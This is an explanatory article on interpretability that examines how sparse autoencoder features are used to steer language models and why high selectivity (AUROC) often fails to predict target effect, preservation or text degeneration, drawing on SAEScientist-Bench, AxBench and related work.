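# Selectivity, target effect and text degeneration when steering with sparse autoencoder features

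## Sparse autoencoder features and the ways of steering with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name, called features. Some features respond to a language, others to a landmark, a type of document or a bug in code. Each feature also has a direction in the model's internal space. In steering, researchers push the model's activity along that direction while it writes and see how the text changes, which requires neither retraining nor a new prompt. A feature may identify texts on a subject almost without error and still have little effect when used for steering, or it may bring the subject into the output but ruin the rest of the answer.

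### Hidden states, encoder and decoder

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it. At each token position, the model has a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer reads and adds to. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the resulting channel, called the residual stream, as a direct path from the model's input to its output. The hidden state at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an edit at an early position can affect everything that follows.

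Single numbers in a hidden state seldom mean anything by themselves, because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. An SAE rests on the assumption that concepts are directions in this space, and that only a few of them are present at any one token. It has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of activations $z$, one for each feature:

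$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from those activations:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

In the first equation, $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one row of weights per feature. Multiplying a row by $h$ gives a score for how well the hidden state matches what that feature detects, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the score. The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. In the second equation, $d_f$ is the decoder direction of feature $f$, a vector with the same dimension as the hidden state, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus this offset.

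Training penalises both the distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the amount of feature activity used to produce $\hat{h}$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, and found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, searched for steering features in public Gemma Scope dictionaries that hold 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

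The encoder determines when a feature fires, while the decoder direction determines what steering adds. Much of the trouble with steering arises because these are separate sets of learned numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as a detector and the decoder as the generative half. They take the decoder directions to show more accurately what a feature represents, since a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal it is meant to find. Training links the two halves, because reconstruction gets worse if the decoder direction $d_f$ doesn't resemble something that the hidden state contains when the feature fires. But the standard training objective doesn't account for what the model's later layers do with that direction. Templeton and colleagues grant that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function in the model, which is one reason they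 steer with features as well as inspecting the texts that activate them.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest intervention adds the decoder direction to the hidden state, multiplied by a steering strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_f$$

The added vector is the same at every token, regardless of how active the feature was there. Its length is $\alpha$ times the length of $d_f$, so using the same $\alpha$ for different features adds vectors of equal length only if the features' directions have equal length.

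Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$. The edit has to make up the difference between $c$ and the current activation:

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

Zero-ablation is clamping to zero, which removes whatever the feature was contributing:

$$h' = h - z_f\, d_f$$

The table shows how much these interventions differ in a made-up example. It lists four tokens on which a feature has different activations, and the multiple of $d_f$ that each intervention adds.

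| Activation at the token | Adding with strength 10 | Clamping to 10 | Zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | +9 | −1 |
| 6 | +10 | +4 | −6 |
| 12 | +10 | −2 | −12 |

Zero-ablation does nothing in the first row because an inactive feature has no activation to remove. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore informative only if the feature was active on that prompt. The same holds for edits that multiply the activation by a factor. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, uses such an edit. It changes the hidden state by (factor − 1) times the current activation times the decoder direction, which is zero when the activation is zero.

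Clamping a feature to a high value $c$ acts on every token, including commas and articles. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, and there clamping to $c$ is the same as adding $c$ times the feature's direction. The two methods differ only where the feature is already active, and clamping can even lower the activation, as in the last row of the table. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tested "minimum clamping", which avoids this by acting only where the activation is below the target. This variant made no significant difference to the steering scores.

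Papers also differ in which tokens they edit. Templeton and colleagues edit every position, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who include the special marker at the start of the text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does not edit the first position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits only the final token in one small model and every non-padding token in the others. The same steering strength can therefore have quite different effects in different set-ups.

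Templeton and colleagues state the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. Clamping a feature for code errors to three times its maximum caused Claude 3 Sonnet to produce an error message for a program with no error. Clamping a feature for addition to five times its maximum caused it to treat a function that multiplies as one that adds, and it gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

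All of these values lie outside the feature's range on ordinary text, and the paper reports that interesting results usually required such values. The reason may be that related features normally fire together, so a single feature steered alone has to make up for the absence of the others. This is a plausible guess that the paper does not test. Near a hundred times the feature's maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

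Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* made feature clamping widely known. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly. The remainder is the reconstruction error:

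$$e = h - \hat{h}$$

The reconstruction error can be large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, so the error could account for as much as about a third of it. The error may contain information that the later layers need, rather than just noise.

Researchers who clamp a feature therefore have a choice to make about $e$. Templeton and colleagues split the hidden state into reconstruction and error, change one activation in the reconstruction and leave the error as it was:

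$$h' = \hat{h} + (c - z_f)\, d_f + e = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

Since $\hat{h}$ and $e$ add up to $h$, adding $e$ back to the edited reconstruction changes $h$ only by the intended edit, regardless of the reconstruction's quality. The clamping formula given earlier assumes that $e$ is added back. Other set-ups pass on the edited reconstruction alone. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error term as optional, and the formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) omits it. Their method raises one activation, decodes, and continues from the result. This both adds the intended push to $h$ and subtracts $e$ from it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the decoder direction directly to the hidden state, without passing the state through the SAE.

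Replacing a model's hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction can make its predictions worse even when no feature is edited. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when run with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This result covers one model and one SAE from 2024, and later SAEs may well do better, but the loss is large enough to distort a steering experiment. If steered text is clumsier than the unmodified model's text, part of the difference may come from the reconstruction rather than the chosen feature.

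The right baseline is the same set-up with no edit. If the experiment discards the error term, the baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction. If the experiment keeps the error term or adds the feature's direction directly, the baseline is the ordinary model, since without the edit the two are identical.

### Selectivity as an AUROC

To find a feature for a concept, researchers usually start by collecting texts that contain the concept and control texts that do not, then measure how well each feature's activation separates the two groups. Since a text has many tokens, they must combine a feature's token activations into one number per text. Tan and colleagues use the mean of the three highest token activations, excluding special tokens, because the single highest value is less stable.

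The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures here how well activation separates concept texts from control texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen control text, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every concept text scores above every control text, while 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

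Suppose a feature has activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0 on four concept texts, and 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five controls. Pairing each concept text with each control gives 20 pairs. The activations of 5, 4 and 3 are higher than those of all five controls, which gives 15 points. The concept text at 0 gets no points against the control at 2 and half a point for each tie with the other four, which adds 2 points. The total is 17 out of 20, an AUROC of 0.85.

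Multiplying every activation by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.85, because it depends only on how the activations rank the texts. It therefore doesn't measure how large the activations are or how strongly one would have to steer to change the output. The AUROC also varies with the choice of control texts. A feature that fires on any mention of Portugal will separate Portuguese prose from English recipes, but will do much worse once the controls include English articles about Portugal.

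For steering, the more serious limitation of AUROC is that its calculation doesn't use the decoder direction $d_f$. If someone replaced $d_f$ with a random vector after training, the feature would keep its AUROC of 0.85, because the encoder alone produces the activations, but steering with the feature would add the random vector. The direction in a trained SAE is less arbitrary, because the reconstruction objective ties it to the concept's presence in the hidden state. A high AUROC is evidence that a feature detects a concept, but what it implies about steering depends on the link between encoder and decoder and on what the later layers do with the direction.

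### Target effect, preservation and degeneration

Judging the steered text itself takes three more measurements:

- **Target effect** is the rise in the target concept in the output under steering, beyond an unsteered or random-direction control.
- **Preservation** is how far the steered model still follows the instruction and keeps its other abilities.
- **Degeneration rate** is the share of steered outputs that are loops, fragments or otherwise collapsed text, compared with the unsteered share.

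The random-direction control pushes the hidden state equally far in a random direction, because a strong push in any direction can change a model's behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering with a random feature reduced models' refusal rates to close to zero on both harmless and harmful prompts. Without a control, an experimenter who had chosen that feature to reduce refusals could have mistaken the drop for a success.

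An invented example shows why target effect, preservation of the instruction and text degeneration need separate scores. A model steered with a feature for cats is asked for three job interview tips and answers: "Cats are cats and the cat is a cat cat cat cat cat." The target effect is high, but the answer contains no interview tips and ends in a loop. A fluent paragraph on how cats wash themselves would fail only on preservation. Golden Gate Claude did better than either when a user asked for a love story. It wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day, which is recognisably a love story and also about the bridge. To distinguish such cases, Tan and colleagues have an automated judge rate the target concept and the preservation of the instruction separately, and flag degenerate text on its own.

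## SAEScientist-Bench and features that separate a concept but steer it poorly

SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, measures selectivity and steering on the same features. It tests AI agents, which are language models that plan and run their own experiments through software tools. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or real estate listings, and must find the feature that best matches it among the 131,072 in one dictionary. The benchmark then compares the agent's feature with one that experts chose for the same concept. The results for the features are more relevant to steering than the contest between agents, and they cover 124 pairings of a task with a decoder direction.

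### The search and the evaluation texts

The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, because earnings reports, portfolio allocation and tax filing each appear at both layer 9 and layer 20. Six concepts are languages, and most of the others are types of document or specialist writing, such as job postings, weather forecasts and clinical symptom reports. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, attempted every task three times, producing 600 submissions.

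An agent searches for features by writing short texts, called probes, and sending up to 64 at a time to a tool. The tool returns either the most active features in the dictionary or the activations of features that the agent names. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. It then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. "Copycat killer" gave 44.00 and "Catalytic converter" gave 24.54, so the agent rejected the candidate because it was detecting the letters. The expert feature gave 30.96 on the windowsill sentence, 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and 0 on "Catalytic converter". Such lookalikes aren't rare. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists another layer-9 feature of this model under the automatic label "cat within words".

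The tool reports only activations. Agents could not steer the model during the search, so they had to pick a feature by its activations without knowing whether it would also steer the model. Tan and colleagues describe the agents as lagging in "causal validation", which is a little unfair because the agents had no way to test causal effects. The restriction is useful for studying steering, though, because it means the benchmark shows what happens when someone selects features by activation alone.

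Agents also never see the texts that determine their scores. Each task has 20:

- Eight positive texts express the concept. For Portuguese, these are ordinary Portuguese sentences about trains, batteries and coffee.
- Eight hard negatives resemble the concept without expressing it. They include English sentences about Portuguese grammar, a Spanish translation of the train sentence and a list of Portuguese words on an English vocabulary sheet.
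- Four neutral texts have no connection with the concept, such as an English sentence about a warranty.

A text's score is again the mean of its three largest token activations. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature shows why the mean is better than the maximum. On the vocabulary list, one token reached 5.56 and no other token activated the feature, so the mean is 1.85. On a real Portuguese sentence about keeping a copy of a document, the highest activation was only 2.96, but three tokens were active and the mean is 2.60. Only the mean correctly ranks the sentence above the list. Over all 20 texts, switching from the maximum to the mean raised this feature's AUROC from 0.969 to 1.

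### Rank and Activation

Two of the benchmark's three scores use only these text scores. Rank measures how prominent the feature is beside the rest of the dictionary. For each positive text, the evaluator sorts all 131,072 features by text score and notes the position of the submitted feature, with inactive features in last place. If $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average position and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert feature's, then

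$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

A feature as prominent as the expert's gets a Rank of 100, and a more prominent one can get up to 200. In the Portuguese task, the expert's feature had an average position of 13 and Sol's about 643, so Sol's Rank is 3.97.

Activation measures selectivity. It rescales the AUROC so that chance performance gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100:

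$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

The controls here are the hard negatives and neutral texts together. Eight positives and twelve controls make 96 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by about two points.

A feature can have a high Activation score and still activate on the controls. The expert features gave a nonzero response to 61 per cent of the hard negatives, but their AUROC against those negatives still averaged 0.992 because they nearly always responded more strongly to the positive texts.

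With so few texts, even a perfect AUROC can depend on a small gap between positive and control scores. The expert feature for Portuguese scored between 14.4 and 25.4 on the positive texts and 13.0 on its highest control, an English sentence about the words "uma" and "não". In the agents' own probes, it scored 33.67 on an English passage about where people speak Portuguese, more than on either of the two Portuguese texts in the same batch, and 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. With passages like these among the controls, its AUROC would have fallen below 1. Tan and colleagues also checked the expert features on the evaluation texts when choosing them, so the features' Activation score is not an independent test.

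### What the Steering score counts

To measure steering, the evaluator gives Gemma 20 everyday instructions per task, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old or drafting an email to reschedule a meeting. The model answers each instruction three times: without steering, with $\alpha d_f$ added at every token position, and with a random vector of the same length added at every token position. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges the three answers twice, in shuffled order and without being told which is which.

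GPT-4o rates each answer's target relevance from 0 to 4 and its preservation of the instruction from 0 to 4. It also flags the answer as degenerate if it is broken, severely repetitive, incoherent or too truncated to use. The Steering score uses only the target relevance. Let $T_f$ be the average relevance of the steered answers, and let $C$ be the average for the unsteered or the random-direction answers, whichever is higher. Then

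$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - C)$$

The factor of 25 turns the largest possible gain, 4 points, into a score of 100. Tan and colleagues call the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 the Target Effect. Subtracting the higher of the two controls means a feature gets no credit for a concept that was already in the answer or that any equally strong push would have produced. Sol's Portuguese feature had an average relevance of 3.55 and both controls had 0, so its Steering score is 88.75 and its Target Effect is 0.8875.

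An invented case shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose a researcher compares two features for weather forecasts. With feature A, the model responds to every instruction by writing "rain tomorrow, rain tomorrow night, rain tomorrow" until it reaches the length limit. With feature B, it explains gravity by describing how raindrops fall, and adds that the child can watch some tomorrow afternoon, when showers are likely. If the other answers are much the same, the averages might look like this:

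| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Target relevance, steered | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Target relevance, unsteered | 0 | 0 |
| Target relevance, random direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Steering score** | **87.5** | **50** |
| Preservation | 0 | 3.5 |
| Degenerate answers | 100% | 0% |

Feature A easily gets the better Steering score, even though it would be useless in practice. The judge's instructions make this outcome more likely because they define the top relevance rating as "dominant and repeated target content", which a loop of forecast phrases fits well. The language tasks are partly protected because the judge must look for connected, grammatical text in the language, but the criteria for the other concepts mostly list things the answer should mention.

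The headline number has the same gap. Overall is the plain average of the three scores:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{\text{Rank} + \text{Activation} + \text{Steering}}{3}$$

Preservation and degeneration appear separately in the paper and have no effect on an agent's place in the ranking.

### High selectivity, modest steering

The table gives the scores of the expert features and of five agents, averaged over all tasks. The AUROC column contains the average Activation score converted back to the original scale, so its values are approximate.

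| Features chosen by | Rank | Activation | AUROC | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 0.995 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 0.965 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 0.959 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 0.960 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 0.951 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 0.950 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

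The best agent on Activation scored about six points below the experts, while the best on Steering scored 26 points below them. The Steering scores also overstate how well the agents' non-expert features steer, because agents sometimes found the expert feature and received its score, as Claude Opus 5 did in 25 of its 60 attempts. On the 13 tasks where every agent submitted a non-expert feature at least once, those features had average Target Effects of only 0.095 to 0.204, depending on the agent.

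The experts' features separated the texts almost perfectly, but their Steering score of 57.75 means that they raised target relevance by only about 2.3 points out of 4. Tan and colleagues also chose most of these features by their activations, so it isn't clear why the experts' features steer so much better than the agents'.

Averages over tasks can't show whether the selective features and the poor steerers were the same features. For that one has to look at individual tasks, and the one that the paper examines most closely, Portuguese, gives a surprising answer. Ten agents submitted six different features in the run that the paper describes. Tan and colleagues present the results as a case of features that separate texts well but fail to steer. The activations they publish for each text allow a check:

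| Portuguese feature chosen by | AUROC | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 | 88.75 |
| Experts and Kimi K3 | 1.00 | 85.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 84.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 0 |

Of the six features, the three that steer are the same three that are selective. The three that fail had poor AUROCs, so choosing by AUROC would have worked well in this task. Rank would have been a worse guide, because Sol's feature, which steered best, was far less prominent in the dictionary than the expert's.

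Real estate listings are a better example of selectivity and steering coming apart:

| Real estate feature | AUROC | Target Effect | Preservation | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.5 | not reported |
| Feature 17219 | 0.917 | 0.900 | 1.1 | 32.5% |
| Feature 84434 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.1 | 52.5% |

The expert feature and 84434 both have a perfect AUROC, but their Target Effects differ by more than a factor of two, so AUROC would not have helped to choose between them. Feature 17219 is the least selective of the three by AUROC, but its Target Effect is close to the highest. The gap between a statistic computed from activations and the steering effect can be much larger. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that for the features with the largest regression coefficients, the coefficients exceeded the measured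 steering effect by two orders of magnitude.

### Selective features that damaged the answers

Feature 84434 is also the clearest case of damage. It has a perfect AUROC and the highest Target Effect of the three, but GPT-4o flagged its answers as degenerate in 21 of 40 judgements, compared with 13 of 40 for feature 17219. Both features scored 1.1 on preservation, where a 1 means the answer barely addresses the instruction. The expert feature scored even lower on preservation and produced much less real estate content.

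The agents chose between these features for reasons that had little to do with any of this. Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected 84434 because it responded to advertisements for things other than housing, and Kimi K3 accepted it because it covered more kinds of listing. On the benchmark's own texts, 84434 was the purer feature, with an AUROC of 1 against 0.917, though Tan and colleagues read the episode as a trade-off between purity and stable output. Sol and Grok avoided the feature with the higher degeneration rate, but their probes had given them no information about degeneration.

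In the clinical symptom task, the steered text stayed fairly fluent but did not follow the instruction. GLM-5.2 had tested its feature with some care. The feature responded to descriptions of a headache and a sore throat, and much less to hospital administration, drug chemistry and a customer complaint. Its response to the history of a healthy accountant with no symptoms was 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible. When the evaluator steered Gemma with this feature and asked it to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma wrote that it was a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes. It then switched to "he", described his worsening breathlessness and started a list of key findings. The response to the accountant's history was probably an early sign of this problem. If the feature partly represented the format of a medical record, steering with it would add that format along with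 the symptoms.

The Portuguese features did far less harm, and their damage is easy to miss in the scores. Asked for a four-line poem about moonlight, Gemma wrote eleven lines when steered with Claude Opus 4.8's feature, mostly repeating the same few phrases about a lighthouse of light, and six lines when steered with the expert feature. Asked to multiply 17 by 24 and explain the calculation, Gemma steered with the expert feature gave the right product, 408, followed by a false formula for multiplication, and then began the explanation again. GPT-4o scored that answer 1 out of 4 for preservation. Over all 20 instructions, Opus 4.8's feature averaged 3.05 for preservation and Sol's averaged 3.53, but their Steering scores were only about four points apart.

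Steering can also damage the text without adding any of the concept. The feature that Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna chose for Portuguese produced no Portuguese words in the published examples. Steering with it made Gemma write English with missing letters and words, and its poem about moonlight consisted of nearly the same four lines three times.

The averages for the agents' non-expert features on the 13 tasks mentioned above suggest that these cases are not isolated. Preservation averaged between 0.95 and 1.12 for every agent, so the typical steered answer barely addressed its instruction. The share of degenerate answers ranged from 21.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash's features to 32.4 per cent for GLM-5.2's.

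Both figures need a baseline, but the paper doesn't report preservation or degeneration rates for the unsteered answers, or degeneration rates for the expert features. Some unsteered answers would probably lose marks too, because the evaluator cuts every answer off at a fixed length, which is 64 tokens in 15 of the 20 tasks. Even in a task with a longer limit, the published unsteered explanation of an HTTP request stops mid-sentence. The cut-off may explain some of the steered answers' low preservation, but it can't explain the difference between 32.5 and 52.5 per cent in the real estate task, where both features had the same limit.

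### Calibration and its limits

The high degeneration rates are surprising because the evaluator chooses each steering strength to avoid degenerate text. For any feature other than the expert's, it tests strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the expert's strength on five separate prompts. A strength qualifies only if at least 90 per cent of the outputs are free of degeneration, which with five prompts means all of them. If no strength qualifies, the evaluator tests weaker ones, down to a sixteenth of the expert's. It then picks the qualifying strength that most often produces keywords for the concept, or the smaller one in a tie.

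Five prompts are too few to reliably catch features that degrade text. A feature that makes a quarter of its answers collapse still has about a 24 per cent chance of producing no collapsed answers on five prompts, and it has several chances to pass because the evaluator tries several strengths. Chance is a less likely explanation for feature 84434, which at its final rate of 52.5 per cent would pass at a given strength only about 2 per cent of the time. Calibration relies on fixed rules and keywords, while GPT-4o assigns the final flags, so the rules may have missed text that GPT-4o classified as collapsed.

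Tan and colleagues did not apply this procedure to the expert features. They fixed each feature's strength in advance, using Neuronpedia's public preset for the cat feature. This makes the comparison of 31.47 with 57.75 less reliable, and the bias could favor either group. An expert feature may run at a strength that would have failed the degeneration check, which could raise its Steering score. Choosing the best of several strengths could raise the scores of the other features.

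If a feature produces no keywords at any strength, all the qualifying strengths tie at zero and the evaluator picks the smallest. That may be why the Portuguese feature chosen by Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna ran at a strength of 80, half that of the features that worked, and its Steering score of 0 applies only to that strength. A higher strength seems unlikely to have helped, since the feature had already badly damaged the English text at 80.

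All of these results come from one model, two of its layers and one family of SAEs. Each Steering score is based on 20 instructions, so a single answer that goes from no target content to the maximum moves the score by five points. Most of the differences between the leading agents on Steering are smaller than that, and smaller than the variation between an agent's own three runs. The gap between the agents and the experts is much too large for either to explain.

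The reliance on GPT-4o is harder to assess because Tan and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, and having the same model judge everything twice does little to reveal its biases. Some of its ratings are hard to defend. It gave the eleven-line poem 4 out of 4 for preservation, although the instruction asked for four lines. For Sol's Portuguese feature, its ratings for target relevance and preservation are identical on 19 of the 20 instructions. One of these is the HTTP explanation, which is almost entirely in Portuguese but received only 2.5 for relevance. The answer's quality seems to have affected GPT-4o's rating of the language, so the two scales may be less independent than the benchmark assumes.

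## AxBench and the difference between input features and output features

SAEScientist-Bench covers 17 concepts. *AxBench*, released in January 2025, had already tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers, comparing SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of finding a direction. SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering. Three groups have since attributed this at least partly to the choice of features, and each has proposed a different way to choose better ones. All three report higher steering scores, though some of the improvement comes from scoring different concepts or changing the test.

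### Detection and steering on the same concepts

The concepts in *AxBench* are Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that include the concept. The controls are ordinary responses from Gemma and hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might be an answer about savings accounts.

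AxBench tests SAEs with two ways of choosing the feature for each concept. The first uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. The second picks the feature that separates the concept's 144 labelled training texts with the highest AUROC. The table gives averages over the four layers, with steering scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
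| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature with highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. The other methods push the hidden state along a single direction, as SAE steering does, but learn the direction from labelled texts. Difference in means subtracts the average hidden state on control texts from the average on concept texts. A linear probe is trained only to classify correctly, while ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, is trained for both detection and steering.

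Choosing the SAE feature by AUROC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The features with the highest AUROC steered better than the labelled ones on 48.8 per cent of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. So a large gain in selectivity made practically no difference to steering. The linear probe had one of the highest AUROCs but steered worse than either SAE entry, which suggests that the gap between detection and steering isn't unique to SAEs.

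Poor labels explain some of the SAEs' low scores. An AUROC of 0.695 for the labelled features means that many labels describe their features badly, and a judge who looks for the wrong concept will miss a real effect. *AxBench* acknowledges that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But picking the feature that best matches each label didn't help, as it should have if bad labels were the whole problem.

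### A score built from three ratings

To score steering, *AxBench* takes ten everyday instructions per concept and has the steered model answer each at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for that concept, and the other five supply the score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for its relation to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score of the answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

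$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is 1 for three ratings of 1, 1.2 for a single 2, 1.5 for two 2s and 2 for three 2s. A loop of forecast phrases, which would get a high Steering score in SAEScientist-Bench, scores 0 in AxBench because its fluency rating is 0.

The score of a single answer is therefore easy to interpret, but the average over answers is not. A feature that produces five perfect answers and five collapsed ones averages 1.0, and so does a feature whose ten answers all get 1 for everything. Jørgensen and Hansen give a real example of an answer that gets 1 for everything. Gemma, steered with a feature for Formula 1, was asked to recall the third verse of a Rick Astley song and made up some halting lines about pole position and the starting grid. Someone who can discard a collapsed answer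 and try again would much prefer the first feature, while someone who needs every answer to be readable would prefer the second.

Since every nonzero score lies between 1 and 2, the share of answers with a nonzero score must lie between half the average score and the average itself. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the labelled SAE features averaged 0.191, so only 10 to 19 per cent of their answers got a nonzero score. At least four in five got a 0 for concept, instruction or fluency, but we can't tell which from the average. A feature that never brings up the concept and one that reduces every answer to repeated text both score 0. One clue is that for every method, the instruction ratings fell steadily as steering strength increased.

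The instruction rating is also more lenient than it sounds. In the judge's prompt, as Arad and colleagues reproduce it, the rating depends only on whether the text is on the topic of the instruction, regardless of grammar, coherence or informativeness. A fluent wrong answer on the right topic can therefore get full marks, so a high score doesn't show that the steered model keeps its other abilities.

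### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that activations are the wrong basis for choosing a steering feature. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes next. To tell them apart, they first use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to a feature's decoder direction, as if that direction were a finished hidden state. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the 20 tokens with the highest scores summarise the feature.

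The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly. Each sentence contributes the token with the highest activation, and the score is the share of these tokens that are among the feature's 20 tokens. If 37 out of 45 match, for example, the score is 0.822.

The output score measures what happens under steering. Arad and colleagues give the model the opening "In my experience," and look at its prediction for the next token, with and without a strong push along the feature's direction. In each case, they find the most likely of the feature's 20 tokens. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

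$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

For any feature with a noticeable effect, the factor in brackets is close to 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 can have at most 99 tokens ahead of it, and Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor is above 0.999. The output score for such features is therefore practically the rise in the probability of one token. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature and requires no texts about the concept.

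Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both. Most features scored high on at most one of the two.

The few features with high input and output scores often promoted words that go with their top token instead of the token itself. One feature's top token was "contact", but steering with it made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses". Its output score was 0.215 because "lenses" was also among its top 20 tokens.

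### The "primary" and "hair" features

Two examples show what the scores measure. In both, the model continues the opening "She saw a", and at low steering strength it writes the same sentence about a woman in black clothes.

The first feature, at layer 8, detects the word "primary". Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. At medium strength the model writes about a teacher, and at high strength it repeats "school" many times, twice as part of "primary school". Arad and colleagues explain this as the model continuing from the word "primary". The direction seems to encode that the current word is "primary", which "school" naturally follows. If steering adds this information at every new token, the model will predict "school" again each time.

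The second feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". At a moderate strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. At a higher strength, it writes only "hair".

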